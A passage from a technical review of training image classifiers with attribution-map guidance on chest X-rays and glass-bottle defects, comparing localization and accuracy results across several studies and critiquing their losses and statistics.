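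| Network | ASP, weight 0 | ASP, weight 0.1 | ASP, weight 1 | Micro-F1, weight 0 | Micro-F1, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

For three of the networks, the lowest nonzero weight, 0.1, gave 74 to 85 percent of the gain at weight 1. ViT-B/32 had a better map at 0.1 than at 1, where its precision also fell from 0.675 to 0.561. It therefore makes sense to start at 0.1 or lower, since the sweep doesn't show how little guidance is enough.

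The F1 changes are harder to interpret because the study trained each configuration only once. Exact-match accuracy, the share of images with all 14 answers correct, is even less informative because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images have none of the findings. A network that never predicted a finding would therefore score 70.7 percent. ViT-B/16's exact-match accuracy rose from 71.5 to 73.6 percent.

Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 DenseNet-121 models, one for each combination of seven diseases, eight training objectives and four weights from 0.25 to 1. As the weight increased, ASP rose and median accuracy stayed about the same, while mean accuracy fell slightly. However, the share of retained pixels inside the boxes fell, even though the loss is one minus this share. They interpret this as a trade-off between broad and concentrated maps.

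A problem with the loss seems at least as likely. The formula sets each pixel to 0 or 1 with a hard threshold, so, as with IoU, the optimizer gets no useful gradient. If the code uses a smoother version, it isn't minimizing the published loss. The threshold also limits how well a map can match the box, because it always counts half of the pixels as salient. If a box covers 10 percent of the image, at most 20 percent of the salient pixels can lie inside it.

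Box plots that pool the seven diseases show that maps are less precise without guidance during training. However, the contrast between a diffuse and a focused map comes from a single X-ray with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The training curves, in which guidance lowers peak accuracy by about 1 percent, also cover only this disease.

Faruqui and Dubey also recommend computing Grad-CAM from the squared difference between the two class scores, rather than from probabilities. Let d be the score for "disease" minus the score for "no disease". The six contrast-based versions they tested are all functions g(d), and Grad-CAM on g(d) gives the map for d multiplied by a single number, g′(d). Normalization cancels this number when it is positive, and in all six versions it is positive whenever d is. The six versions therefore give the same map for every diseased image that the network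 classifies correctly. The reported differences must come from misclassified images, numerical effects or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because each combination was run only once.

### Small targets

A lesion may cover a tiny part of an X-ray, while an object such as a bicycle often fills much of a photograph. In *Attri-Net*, guidance raised EPG on ChestX-ray8 from 0.343 to 0.733 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but only from 0.047 to 0.120 for atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). The researchers conclude that guidance helps less with small lesions. Atelectasis had the smaller absolute gain, but its score grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for cardiomegaly. For pleural thickening on VinDr-CXR, full guidance raised EPG from 0.010 to 0.022, so about 98 percent of the attribution was still outside the boxes.

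Some of these low scores come from the map's coarse resolution. ViT-B/32 divides the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its Grad-CAM map has one value per patch. A lesion box of 16 by 16 pixels covers a quarter of a patch, so a map that highlights only the correct patch would have an ASP of about 0.25 at best. *Learning from the Right Regions* reports scores near zero for maps that are visibly close to the right structure, and warns against comparing findings whose boxes differ greatly in size.

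### Defects in glass bottles

The bottle images come with exact outlines of the defects, so a loss that sets a target for every pixel doesn't reward attribution on intact glass. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues used 209 intact and 63 defective bottles, and in half the settings they added 60 synthetic defect images that had no masks. They trained each network five times per setting.

Their map is the average of all channels in the last convolutional layer. It needs no gradient, so training avoids double backpropagation. But it is the same for every class and doesn't reflect how much weight the classifier gives each channel, so strictly speaking it is an activation map rather than an attribution map.

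Pixel-AUROC, the localization measure, is the probability that a random defect pixel has a higher value than a random intact pixel, so chance level is 0.5. Arrows point from ordinary to guided training.

| Network | Data | Pixel-AUROC | p-value | Classification AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | Real | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.051 | 0.961 → 0.949 |
| EfficientNetB0 | With synthetic | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.975 → 0.977 |
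| MobileNetV2 | Real | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.020 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| MobileNetV2 | With synthetic | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.238 | 0.983 → 0.986 |
| ResNet50 | Real | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.008 | 0.834 → 0.774 |
| ResNet50 | With synthetic | 0.454 → 0.509 | 0.023 | 0.890 → 0.844 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Real | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.656 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| ConvNeXt-T | With synthetic | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.217 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

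Four of the eight settings improved significantly at the 5 percent level. Only EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons, which divides 0.05 by 8. The study reports no significant change in classification, but ResNet50's AUC fell by 6.0 and 4.6 points, and a real loss can easily go undetected with five runs.

ConvNeXt-T didn't respond to the loss. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues think this is because of the layer they chose. In the other three networks, the last convolution mixes the channels, while in ConvNeXt-T it filters each channel separately, and averaging the results may give an almost flat map with little useful gradient. They did not check the gradients. The explanation fits the large variation between runs, since tiny changes can reorder the pixels of a flat map. It also fits the network's Grad-CAM maps, which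 scored 0.877 on real data with or without guidance, so its features contained the location of the defects.

On Grad-CAM maps, guidance brought a significant improvement only for ResNet50. PatchCore is a better option for a factory that mainly needs to find the defect. It learns what intact bottles look like and flags deviations, and it reached a Pixel-AUROC of 0.983 without any masks.

### Masks that need experts

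Radiologists' time is expensive, so few medical datasets have boxes for every image. In ChestX-ray8, 880 of the 108,948 X-rays have them. Because organs appear in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, *Attri-Net* merges the boxes from a few dozen images of each disease into one approximate mask and applies it to all training images without boxes.

Guidance on the boxed images alone raised EPG from 0.158 to 0.201. The merged masks alone raised it to 0.313, and combining them with the real boxes raised it to 0.327. On VinDr-CXR, where every image has boxes, guidance with individual boxes beat the merged masks on average, but not for the two findings with the lowest scores. For pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lung), EPG was 0.052 with merged masks and 0.031 with individual boxes.

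This annotation shortcut wouldn't work for bicycles, which can be anywhere in a photograph. It also has limits on X-rays. ChestX-ray8 has no bounding boxes for two of the five diseases, so the researchers used a 300 by 300 pixel square in a 320 by 320 image. That mask covers 88 percent of the image and excludes little more than the border.

### Diagnostic context and tests with changed data

Guidance lowered Attri-Net's AUC on all three datasets. The researchers suggest that the unguided network had exploited irrelevant features, but it may also have used relevant ones. Diseases occur together, and an enlarged heart can make fluid in the lungs more likely. A mask that covers only the fluid treats the heart as background, so guidance discourages a cue that a doctor might reasonably use. The relevant region is clearer in an image of a cracked bottle, because the crack itself makes the bottle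 defective.

The Attri-Net paper tests a known shortcut by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart. Without guidance, 74.7 percent of the text's pixels were among the top tenth of pixels in the network's average map for the disease. Guidance with a mask that excluded the text reduced this to 0.2 percent. Both figures describe only the map, so they don't show whether the predictions still depended on the text. A direct test would add the text to X-rays of normal hearts, remove it from X-rays of enlarged hearts, and compare the predictions.

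Viviano and colleagues built two medical tasks in which the imaging site or the angle of view was linked to the disease, then changed that link in the test images. In these tests, which included RRR, they found that better attribution maps don't reliably go with better generalization.

A simpler task with drawings of crosses shows that the map can also wrongly suggest that a network relies on a misleading cue. The researchers trained one network on images in which they had shuffled all pixels outside the mask, so it never saw the cue. It classified the changed test images well, yet its map still highlighted the cue. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a scanner that alters the contrast of the whole X-ray also changes the area inside the mask, as the color tint does in cFMNIST.
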